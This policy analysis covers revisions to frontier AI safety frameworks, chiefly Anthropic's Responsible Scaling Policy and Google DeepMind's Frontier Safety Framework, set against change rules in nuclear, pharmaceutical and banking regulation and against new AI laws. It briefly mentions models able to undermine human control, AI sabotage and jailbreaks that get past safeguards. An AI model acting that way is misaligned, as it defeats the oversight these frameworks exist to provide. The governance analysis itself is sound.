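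Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework is mostly tighter. It adds "tracked" capability levels, which trigger an assessment when a model could cause significant but not yet severe harm. One covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another covers models stealthy and aware enough of their situation that they might undermine human control. The framework now also recommends protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, called the new version a meaningful improvement, but noted that Google doesn't explain how significant harm differs from severe harm and promises to involve outsiders only "as needed".

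The same version adds a condition for new evaluations that is easy to miss. At the time of the Deep Think dispute, Google's framework called for new evaluations whenever an update brought meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also requires the company to believe that the increase could "materially undermine the justification" for considering the risk acceptable. Under this wording, Google could have agreed that Deep Think had improved enormously and still not had to reassess it. Google may only have written down how it already interpreted the rule in February, but an extra condition can only make reassessment rarer. The GovAI reviewer, who went through the changes carefully, praised this part of the framework as clearer.

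### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

Anthropic's May 2025 footnote mattered because the company activated its ASL-3 security standard that month. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as skilled employees secretly working for a foreign government. The new text excluded all state-compromised insiders, along with sophisticated insiders acting on their own.

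Anthropic explained in the changelog that the biological danger it had in mind came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It considered this more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, than through theft of the weights, which few employees would be capable of anyway. The argument is reasonable, but one employee who put the weights online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

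This is a loosening, though perhaps a defensible one. If the old wording did cover such insiders, as some of Anthropic's staff thought, the company probably could not have met its own standard in time. Less than a year later, Google DeepMind added background checks and dedicated insider-risk teams to its own recommendations.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most people took this to mean that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0 dropped that language. For each capability threshold, the policy now sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what it thinks the whole industry should do.

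| Matter | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Implied a pause | Promises delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Security against theft by states | Required for some future models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Model able to replace an entry-level AI researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risk of misaligned goals | No longer a threshold |
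| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI models | Not a separate category | Added |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk Reports every three to six months, judging overall risk |
| Plans for better safeguards | Future standards, mostly undefined | Public Roadmap of specific goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it loses its lead. And if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match them before going ahead. Neither situation seems likely while several companies have similar capabilities, because one rival with such a model and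 weak safeguards is enough to rule out both.

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one developer can't control the total risk. It argued that if it paused and others didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose the ability to do useful safety research. The other reason was the pressure, described by Holden Karnofsky, to find that models hadn't crossed a threshold.

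The old promise to pause was also weaker than many people thought. GovAI traced an escape clause through the earlier versions. In 2023, the clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, the second version extended it to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The promise had therefore depended on what competitors did for more than a year before Anthropic dropped it.

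When Anthropic moved this condition from a footnote to the main text, it also changed the default. Previously, it started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. Now it starts from weaker ones and raises them if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. When nobody knows what competitors are doing, which must be most of the time, the old rule required the stronger safeguards and the new one doesn't.

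In return, the public gets more information. A Risk Report must cover every publicly released model, as well as internal models that pose significant extra risk. Anthropic must admit when its models pose a high risk, even if rival models are just as dangerous, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify going ahead. If the argument depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Roadmap is less binding, because Anthropic says only that it will "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because it couldn't achieve it.

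### Was the trade worth it?

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote GovAI's assessment, were rather negative at first but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the extra risk from its models. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else in exchange. They preferred the third option, and noted that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place.

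Even so, they raised many concerns. A report that risk is unacceptably high will alarm people less than a pause would. Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. It could have made more promises that didn't depend on rivals, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals. Other companies might copy the loosening without the transparency. They also argued that if collective action is the real problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

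Critics who felt misled have a good case. Anthropic let many people believe that its promise was binding, and Williams and Freund agree that it failed to correct them. A Risk Report does not compensate an employee or a legislator who relied on that promise. The broken promise also makes Anthropic's new promises less credible, including the one to keep publishing these reports.

In November, Anthropic had to apply the new policy to the case that had worried Karnofsky. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on the 10th, Anthropic amended its share-offering prospectus to say that it had met its AI research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Under version 2.2, the nearest equivalent threshold called for security against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky had seen no plausible way to provide without a pause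 or something close to it. The current policy lets development continue while calling for ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of critical AI development, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and reports on all of this.

This shows fairly clearly how much protection the rewrite removed if Anthropic would have kept the old promise, but Williams and Freund had already thought a pause unlikely. The thresholds also differ, since the old one concerned what a model could do. Anthropic doesn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, meets even the new one.

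The same episode offers some support for Anthropic's argument about incentives. Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of forecasts, before the evidence required it to. METR had calculated from the company's unredacted figures that progress was 1.97 times as fast as the baseline, just short of the doubling the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not crossed it by mid-July. A company facing a compulsory pause would probably have found reasons to wait for better data.

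### Smaller changes since February

Anthropic has both tightened and loosened its policy since then. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers, which makes it harder for managers to choose friendly ones.

Version 3.3 reworded the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing make and use weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. Anthropic says it revised the threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, observed that the company's threshold definitions had gone from simple to more specific. Extra detail can make a threshold easier to test, but it can also exclude dangerous models that the simpler wording would have covered.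 Anthropic's one-line summary doesn't show which happened here, so a reader has to work through the redline, and some knowledge of biology would help.

Before version 3.4, Anthropic promised to share unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. It now promises to share them with at least 200 employees and to give other cleared staff a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it weakens a safeguard, because under version 3.0 Anthropic relied on cleared staff to read the full reports and object if the public version left out too much. Two hundred readers are still a lot, and the same update requires Anthropic to disclose in general terms when it has redacted something.

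### The wider pattern

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) makes the broadest claim that companies are loosening their frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators across six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

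The index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause on their own if they approached dangerous limits. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost", and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still got the best grade for its framework, a B−, ahead of OpenAI (C+), Google DeepMind (C), Meta (C−) and xAI (D). The other four companies had no framework.

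These are informed opinions, and in the detailed findings the criticism of the companies' retreats appears to come from only one or two of the seven reviewers. The institute also isn't neutral about pauses, since one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. But anyone can check the claims about OpenAI and Anthropic against the published texts. Google's text also partly supports the index. It describes some of the company's safeguards as effective for society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and it lets Google accept a level of security because it matches what others apply to similar models.

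The case against Meta is harder to assess, because its new framework may well be a better document even though it commits the company to less. Reviewers said that the framework covers a narrower range of risks, leaves thresholds undisclosed and weakens the commitment to pausing. They also praised its threat modelling, and Meta rose from sixth place overall to fourth.

None of these companies had much in its framework to loosen. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not said how much risk they would tolerate or what capability level would make them pause development.

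Low scores like these worsen both dangers in this debate. If audits froze the frameworks, they would preserve weak ones. And a company doesn't need to amend a promise vague enough to allow whatever it wants to do. Anthropic never clearly defined the higher safeguards in its old policy, so part of what it gave up in February was a promise with little content.

### Why a compliance review would miss it

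A compliance reviewer checks conduct against the framework's current text, so a company can improve its result by deleting a commitment it doesn't meet. Suppose a company's framework has 20 items and the company fails two. The reviewer reports 90% compliance. If the company deletes those two items, the next reviewer reports 100%, although the company's conduct hasn't changed. Someone who reads only the reviews would think safety had improved.

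Anthropic's insider exclusion could have worked this way. A reviewer checking the ASL-3 security standard in June 2025 would have had no reason to ask about sophisticated insiders, because the standard no longer covered them. A month or two earlier, the reviewer might have asked how the company planned to stop such insiders.

The yearly outside review in Anthropic's policy would catch some improper revisions, such as one that the board hadn't approved, or one that took effect before the company had published it along with a record of the changes. But if the board followed every step and approved a much weaker policy, the reviewer would correctly report full compliance. The reviewer would also have to keep track of which version applied when, and a review of the year to September 2026 would cover six versions.

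Compliance reviews are much better at catching lapses in conduct. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month lapse, from May 2025 to April 2026, which Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report. A competent reviewer with access to the company's systems could have found it much sooner by checking where the filters were running. The reviewer would then at least have had to consider whether the policy's lighter rules for trusted users excused it.

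Some loosening doesn't require a new version of the framework. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which warn that a model may be getting close to a critical level. If a model sets off the alert but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level still distant, its response "may include updating the alert threshold". The company would be following its framework whether the update corrected an alert that goes off too early, which is the kind of improvement ossification would prevent, or silenced one that works.

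An adequacy reviewer could notice a loosening only by looking for it. METR judges Anthropic's evidence in its reviews, and a company can make a sound argument that it meets a standard it has just lowered. A reviewer could start with the list of policy changes in the August Risk Report. For now, think-tank researchers, journalists and bloggers do most of the work of comparing old and new frameworks.

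### Is "quietly" fair?

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company in April 2025 of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He had noticed that OpenAI no longer required safety tests of all fine-tuned models (versions given further training for a particular purpose) and had left this out of its list of changes. "Quietly" seems fair for that change, but it doesn't describe the clause on rivals or the removal of persuasion, which OpenAI announced and Fortune reported the next day.

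The word "quietly" is mostly unfair to Anthropic. The company lists the changes in every version and has published redlines for most of the recent ones. It announced version 3.0 prominently, and Karnofsky defended dropping the pause promise at length. But Anthropic published no redline for that version, where readers most needed help, and didn't explain why it had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the framework. Because version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, a redline might not have helped much, but a table of deleted commitments would have.

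Google DeepMind gave version 3.1 less publicity than any earlier version, adding a note to the September 2025 announcement instead of publishing a new one. Since version 3.1 mostly tightened the framework, the company doesn't seem to have been hiding bad news. A developer that updates its framework often will probably stop issuing a press release each time, and outsiders will then have to watch for changes themselves.

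Publishing a framework also helps only if people read its conditions. Anthropic's broader escape clause was public from October 2024, yet many people were surprised in 2026 to learn how conditional the promise had been.

Anthropic has been less open about applying its thresholds than about rewording them. Zinner found that the company had disclosed its decision that it had met the AI research threshold in the amended prospectus, but found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it planned to publish more soon about how fast its research was accelerating.

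## How do nuclear power, medicines and banking revise audited procedures?

An AI developer that writes its own framework also decides when to change it. Nuclear plant operators, drug makers and large banks have less freedom, because regulators have accepted many of their procedures and written rules determine which changes a company can make alone. Companies and regulators have had decades to find the faults in these rules.

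### Quality assurance at American nuclear plants

A nuclear plant's quality-assurance programme describes how the operator checks its own work, including inspections, staff training and supplier audits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews and accepts the description, and the regulation 10 CFR 50.54(a) governs later changes.

The NRC introduced the rule in January 1983 to stop operators from loosening their programmes. Some had been changing them without telling the agency, and in a few cases the new programme no longer met NRC regulations. Since then, operators have been able to make a change without applying first only if it doesn't reduce the commitments the NRC accepted. To reduce a commitment, an operator must apply to the NRC, giving the reason and explaining why the programme would still meet the agency's basic quality criteria. If the NRC doesn't reply within 60 days, the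 operator can treat the change as accepted.

In June 1995, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to relax the rule. Norry (1995) circulated the petition inside the agency in *Petition for Rulemaking (PRM-50-62) by the Nuclear Energy Institute*. The institute clearly complained of ossification, saying that operators sometimes hesitated to improve their programmes because the NRC might interpret an improvement as a reduction, and arguing about it would take too much work. The disputed changes included reorganising the company, auditing some activities less often, and adopting a newer national standard that did the same job with better technology.

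Some of these surely were reductions, since auditing an activity less often reduces a commitment on any ordinary reading, even if it makes no difference to safety. The costs were also small. The institute put them at over $1 million a year for the industry, or roughly $10,000 for each of the 110 or so reactors then running. If the rule did serious harm, it was by keeping operators from proposing improvements, an effect the petition asserted but did not measure.

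The age of the programmes is better evidence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999) notes that most plants were still committed to quality standards published in the late 1970s. Switching to a newer standard could count as a reduction even if the NRC had approved the newer standard. As with password expiry, many organisations may have kept the old version out of habit or because it worked well enough, but a plant that wanted to switch had a regulatory reason not to.

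### What the NRC freed in 1999

The NRC agreed that the rule was too strict, because it kept operators from freely making changes that hardly mattered for safety. From 26 April 1999, it stopped treating six kinds of change as reductions:

- adopting a quality standard newer than the plant's current one, if the NRC has approved it
- using an exception that the NRC has already approved in a written safety evaluation, if the same reasons apply at this plant
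- replacing specific job titles with generic ones
- replacing detailed organisation charts with generic ones or with text
- deleting passages that repeat standards the plant already follows
- reorganising, as long as quality staff keep their authority and their independence from cost and schedule pressure

The last four are mostly paperwork. The first two could improve how a plant works, but both depend on an earlier NRC approval. The institute had wanted operators to be able to adopt newer standards even if the NRC hadn't endorsed them. The NRC didn't allow this, so an operator that invents a better method still has to consider whether it reduces a commitment.

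The exception for earlier approvals was also hard to use in practice, because before 1997 the NRC's approval letters didn't explain why it had accepted a change. Other plants couldn't tell whether the same reasoning applied to them. The agency offered to write the missing evaluations on request. A regulator that records its reasons can save the next company much of the work of justifying a similar change.

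The main disagreement was over what should replace the old test. The institute wanted to use the test in 10 CFR 50.59, the regulation on physical changes to a plant. At the time, that test required an operator to get approval for any change that made a known accident more likely or more harmful, made a new kind of accident possible, or reduced a safety margin. This sounds more sensible than counting commitments, since it is based directly on danger.

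The NRC rejected the Nuclear Energy Institute's proposed test because nobody could do the calculation it required. In *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute*, the staff's paper to the commissioners, Travers (1998) explains that engineers can work out how a new pump affects the availability of safety equipment, but not how a new training course affects it. Neither the industry nor the NRC had measured how much any single quality control contributed to safety. The staff feared that operators using the test could make harmful changes on their own, such as reducing the independence of inspectors.

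Comparing commitments is a cruder test, but a reviewer can do it with two documents. Travers says the test had worked since 1983 but had become inappropriate, because experience had since shown which parts of a quality programme mattered most.

All eleven letters from the industry supported the petition to relax it, and all six from private citizens were opposed. The citizens worried that operators would cut quality requirements for spent-fuel storage, and that nobody had good indicators for monitoring the effects. Some saw the petition as part of a wider effort to save money by eliminating safety jobs.

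NRC staff also planned a second, more ambitious relaxation, which never took effect. It would have let an operator change anything in its programme that still met the basic criteria, as long as the operator tracked whether the programme was working. According to the NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (2000), participants at a workshop that June acknowledged that the 1999 amendment had already greatly reduced the burden, and the institute withdrew the rest of its petition.

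This makes similar complaints about rigid rules seem a little less alarming. Freeing six narrow categories of change, four of them clerical, satisfied the industry, so trivial changes had probably caused much of the friction. Operators may also not have wanted the extra monitoring that more freedom would have brought. Even this modest relaxation took effect nearly four years after the petition. The NRC estimated that it would save an average of 40 hours of paperwork per submission.

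Part 53 of the federal regulations (online edition, eCFR), a newer set of rules written with advanced reactors in mind, keeps the old test. Operators can change a quality programme without approval only if they don't reduce its commitments.

### Emergency plans and the meaning of "effectiveness"

The NRC's test for changes to emergency plans is closer to what the public cares about. Under 10 CFR 50.54(q), an operator can change its plan without approval if an analysis shows that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness and that the plan still meets the agency's standards. The operator must keep the analysis and send the NRC a summary within 30 days of the change. A change that reduces effectiveness requires a licence amendment, which involves public notice and a chance to request a hearing.

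Suppose a plant has promised to maintain 50 sirens and wants to replace ten of them with phone alerts that reach more people. If the sirens were a commitment under the quality-assurance rule, removing ten would look like a reduction. Under the emergency-planning rule, the operator could argue that the public would be warned at least as well. The operator could be wrong, since the phone network might fail in the same storm that damages the plant. The emergency-planning rule allows better substitutes but relies on the operator's own analysis, which an inspector may not examine until the sirens are gone.

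"Effectiveness" caused trouble because the NRC hadn't defined it. In 2011 the agency amended the rule to define a reduction in effectiveness as a change that makes the operator less capable of performing an emergency planning function during a radiological emergency. The definition narrows the argument to particular functions, such as notifying the public, although people can still disagree about whether a phone alert does that as well as a siren.

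The same difficulty arises in other nuclear rules. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has proposed definitions of "change" and "decrease in safeguards effectiveness" for plants' security plans. When it revised the rule for physical changes to plants, it explained that its staff and the industry had been interpreting the old wording differently. The old rule required approval for any increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident, while the new one requires it only for a "more than minimal increase". Operators no longer need approval for changes with negligible effects, but they now have to agree with the NRC on what is minimal.

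### The overhaul proposed in 2026

On 1 July 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed much bigger changes to reactor licensing. *NRC Proposes Most Comprehensive Modernization of Reactor Licensing in Decades* (2026) quotes NRC chairman Ho Nieh as saying that the regulations "have not kept pace with new technologies and our energy needs". The agency aimed to have a final version ready for the commissioners around the end of the year or early in 2027.

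Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that a nuclear plant's safety report describes the computer methods used to analyse accidents, so an operator may need a licence amendment to use a better method. Under one of the NRC's proposals, operators could change some of these methods without asking the agency if they had an NRC-approved programme for checking that their models were credible. For those changes, the agency would review how the operator tests its methods instead of approving each new method.

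The proposal also includes optional quality-assurance criteria as an alternative to those that have applied since 1970. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes a graded approach, in which equipment that matters more for safety gets stricter treatment. Power Magazine reports that operators would also get more flexibility to change their emergency plans.

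These changes could be overdue improvements, but some may not be. The NRC was carrying out a presidential order to revise its regulations wholesale, and it estimates that the package would save the agency and the industry $1.86 billion. Under the new quality criteria, the NRC could stop overseeing some suppliers, which may free inspectors for more important work or let bad components through. The proposal's wording isn't enough to tell which, and the agency still lacks the measurements that would have answered the question in 1998.

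### How drug makers change a manufacturing process

A medicine's licence covers both what it contains and how the company makes it. The application includes details such as equipment, ingredients, temperatures and tests, and for a long time it was often unclear which of these the company had to keep. A cautious company would treat nearly all of them as binding.

The ICH Q12 guideline is meant to fix this. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and the industry agree on technical standards, adopted it in November 2019. Its central idea is the "established condition", a detail of the product or process that is legally binding because it is necessary to assure quality. The company proposes a list of these conditions and the regulator approves it. If the company later changes one, it has to tell the regulator. It can change everything else under its own quality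 system, and inspectors can still look at the records.

A company that understands its process better can have fewer established conditions, and so more freedom to change the process. Suppose it mixes a powder for ten minutes at a fixed speed before pressing it into tablets. If it doesn't know why this works, both the time and the speed will probably be established conditions. If it can measure how evenly the ingredients have mixed, that evenness can be the established condition instead, and staff can adjust the time and speed as they like.

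The riskiest changes to established conditions need approval before the company makes them, while moderate and lower-risk changes need only a notification. American law already had a more detailed version of these rules. A company needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a major change. For a moderate change, it notifies the FDA and, depending on the type of change, either waits 30 days or starts selling the changed product as soon as the agency receives the notice. It describes minor changes in an annual report.

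ICH Q12 also covers change protocols that a regulator approves in advance. Suppose a company expects to replace a slow purity test with a faster one. It sends the regulator a plan that describes how it will compare the tests, how many batches it will use and what results would count as success. If the regulator approves the plan, the company runs the comparison. It can then report the change in a lighter category, which the regulator agreed to earlier, only if the results meet the criteria. This is much like a bridge study with the pass mark fixed beforehand.

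Under the protocol, the company and the regulator have their argument before either knows the results. The company can't choose a convenient pass mark after seeing the data, and the regulator can't easily invent new objections. But the protocol takes extra work at the start, so it suits changes that a company can foresee or expects to make for several products. It helps little with a problem that nobody anticipated.

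### Waiting for fifty regulators

A company that sells a medicine worldwide needs many regulators to accept the same change. Quality specialists from large drug companies, led by Anders Vinther and Emma Ramnarine, have reported that getting one change approved everywhere typically takes three to five years. In the meantime, a factory may have to make the old version for some countries and the new version for others. The specialists argue that this discourages companies from improving their processes and can contribute to shortages.

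These specialists work for companies that would benefit from lighter rules, and approval times are much easier to measure than improvements that nobody attempted. But the arithmetic makes long delays quite believable. Suppose 50 regulators each have a 90% chance of deciding within a year, independently of one another. The chance that all 50 do so is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, compared with 59% for five regulators. The company has to wait for the slowest regulator, so it can face a long delay even if each one usually decides within a year.

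ICH Q12 can shorten this only where regulators accept it. The European Union adopted the guideline but gave priority to its own rules on changes to medicines, which didn't include the idea of established conditions. The EU later amended those rules, and since January 2025 companies have had more scope to group changes that affect several products. Grouping cuts duplicate work but gives the reviewer more to read at once.

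### How EU banks change their risk models

Large European banks can use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default. The estimates are used to calculate the bank's risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones and determine how much capital the bank must have. Lower risk estimates save the bank money, so it has an interest in producing them, just as an AI developer assessing its own model has an interest in finding it safe.

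The EU's Delegated Regulation 529/2014 sorts changes to credit-risk models into three categories, using a list of named changes along with numerical thresholds.

| What the bank must do | Changes covered |
|---|---|
| Get the supervisor's approval | Major changes on the list, such as a new definition of default; or a fall of at least 1.5% in the bank's total risk-weighted assets for credit, or 15% in those the model covers |
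| Give two months' notice | Lesser changes on the list; or a fall of at least 5% in the risk-weighted assets the model covers |
| Report afterwards, at least once a year | Everything else |

The thresholds apply only to falls in risk-weighted assets. If a new model makes loans look riskier, the bank needs approval only if the change is on the list. This makes loosening harder than tightening, and it works because both the bank and its supervisor can calculate risk-weighted assets. The supervisor can use a fall to decide which changes to examine, but a fall doesn't prove that the new model is worse, since the old one may have exaggerated the risk.

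Numerical thresholds also give banks an incentive to split large changes into smaller ones. Suppose a bank wants to reduce the risk-weighted assets covered by a model from €10 billion to €8.4 billion, which would save it €128 million of capital at the basic 8% requirement. This 16% fall would need approval. If the bank split the change into two equal steps of about 8.3%, it would only have to give notice. With four steps of about 4.3%, it could report each one afterwards, provided that none was on the list.

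The regulation forbids banks from splitting a material change in this way, and requires them to choose the stricter category when in doubt. The ban on splitting is hard to enforce, because a supervisor who receives four small changes over two years has to realise that they belong together, and the bank may have had honest reasons for making them separately.

Approvals also create a great deal of work. From 2016 to 2021, the European Central Bank, which supervises the largest banks in the euro area, carried out 200 investigations of internal models at 65 banks and made more than 5,000 findings. Banks then had to fix the problems, and some of the fixes were themselves changes that needed approval. New rules can also create approval work. When the EU standardised the definition of default from 2021, banks needed approval to change their models to comply.

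The EU has amended the regulation as the types of permitted model have changed. It added market-risk models in 2015. Its 2024 banking law stopped banks from using their own models to set capital for operational risks such as fraud and computer failures, which made part of the regulation obsolete. The European Banking Authority has also drafted a revision of the rules for credit-risk models.

### Splitting, disputes and backlogs

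| Procedure | Who decides | Main test | Small changes | Later amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear quality assurance | Operator; NRC for reductions | Does the change reduce an accepted commitment? | Operator makes them and reports periodically | Six kinds of change freed in 1999; optional new criteria proposed in 2026 |
| Nuclear emergency plans | Operator; NRC for reductions | Does the change reduce the plan's effectiveness? | Operator analyses them and reports within 30 days | "Reduction in effectiveness" defined in 2011; more flexibility proposed in 2026 |
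| Medicine manufacturing | Company; regulator for riskier changes | Does the change affect an established condition, and how risky is it? | Company notifies the regulator or keeps its own records | EU rules on changes amended from 2025 |
| EU banks' credit-risk models | Bank; supervisor for material changes | Is the change on the list, or does estimated risk fall too far? | Bank gives notice before or after | Market-risk models added in 2015; credit-risk revision drafted |

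Splitting a change into smaller ones is easiest where a numerical threshold separates the categories, as in banking, but a company can do it under any of these rules. A nuclear operator could remove inspections one at a time, supporting each removal with a plausible analysis that shows no loss of effectiveness. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare the current procedure with the one it originally accepted, not just with last year's.

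Regulators can reduce disputes over what counts as a reduction by listing examples, as the NRC did in 1999, or by measuring the effect, as banking supervisors do. Lists are simple to apply but omit changes nobody has thought of yet, so they favour familiar improvements over new ones. Measurement can handle new kinds of change, but only if everyone trusts the measure. The banks' thresholds are based on risk-weighted assets, which are calculated with the models under review, so they are less objective than they look.

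Deadlines help with backlogs. The NRC's 60-day limit on quality-assurance changes keeps operators from waiting indefinitely for a reply, and the FDA's 30-day notices work similarly. But a deadline doesn't give a regulator more reviewers, so if too many applications arrive, changes will go through because nobody read them in time. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) compares nine auditing regimes and roughly estimates that a public body auditing advanced AI in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences.

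### How different is AI?

AI companies change their procedures much faster than any of these industries. The NRC's 60-day review deadline is quick for a plant that may run for decades, but Anthropic's last four framework revisions came 27 to 43 days apart, so each would have taken effect before the review of the previous one was due. During a three-year wait for approval, as in medicines, companies would release many generations of models. Audits of AI also go out of date faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

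The lack of agreed measures is probably the harder problem. Drug companies can test whether a tablet contains the right dose, and banks can at least calculate how a new model affects their capital. AI developers have no common unit for measuring how much protection a framework provides. Stein and colleagues note that the harms advanced AI may cause to third parties are hard to estimate reliably. A rule requiring approval for any revision that increased the risk of catastrophe by 5% would be impossible to apply.

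AI frameworks are therefore most like the nuclear quality-assurance programmes of the 1990s, whose effect on safety nobody could calculate. The NRC compared commitments instead, and later used its experience to decide which ones operators could change freely. By then it had about 16 years of experience with the rule, and the plants had changed fairly little. AI developers have had published frameworks for three years, and the models they cover have changed enormously.

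## What do current laws and company rules require when a framework changes?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules on revising AI safety frameworks, but these mainly require the developer to disclose what it changed and why. No AI developer needs a regulator's permission to revise its framework, whereas a nuclear operator needs permission to reduce a commitment that its regulator has accepted.

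### The three state laws

California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026 to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, security and updates to the framework itself.

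The company must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a company that reviews the framework and changes nothing has met this requirement. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define "material modification". It's unclear whether replacing the saturated biology test would count, but a cautious company would probably publish a justification anyway, since posting a paragraph online takes little effort.

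California doesn't require companies to send their frameworks to any state agency. The Attorney General can sue a company that fails to publish an adequate framework, makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, or doesn't follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has the same yearly review and 30-day rule as California's law. But it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California's law only requires a company to describe its approach.

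New York will also have a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), this office can write regulations and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the original limits were ten times as high.

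The amendment also removed a useful record-keeping requirement. The original text, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required companies to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol with "records and dates of any updates or revisions". Under the new version, only companies that have redacted something must keep unredacted information, and they must keep it for five years. The new version does not require companies to keep old versions of their protocols available for the public to compare.

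Illinois became the third state to enact an AI safety law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the law's main addition is a compulsory annual independent audit. The framework and audit requirements start in January 2028.

### The European code

Developers of general-purpose models can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, or they can show this in another way (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

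A developer that signs the code's safety chapter commits to creating a framework, implementing it and keeping it up to date. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains how and why the framework has changed. The developer must give the Commission's AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

Signatories must also reassess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think the framework has become inadequate or that they are no longer following it. A serious incident or a model with materially different capabilities could provide such grounds. The reassessment must cover both adequacy and compliance, whereas the American laws let companies decide what their yearly review covers.

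| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of framework rules | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement due a year later |
| Periodic review | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least yearly | At least every 12 months, sooner if there are grounds for doubt |
| Material change | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | No minimum; every update counts |
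| Deadline | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Five business days |
| Justification | Published with the new version | Published with the new version | Published with the new version | Changelog |
| Recipient | Public | Public; state office may ask for copies | Public; auditor can see unredacted version | AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

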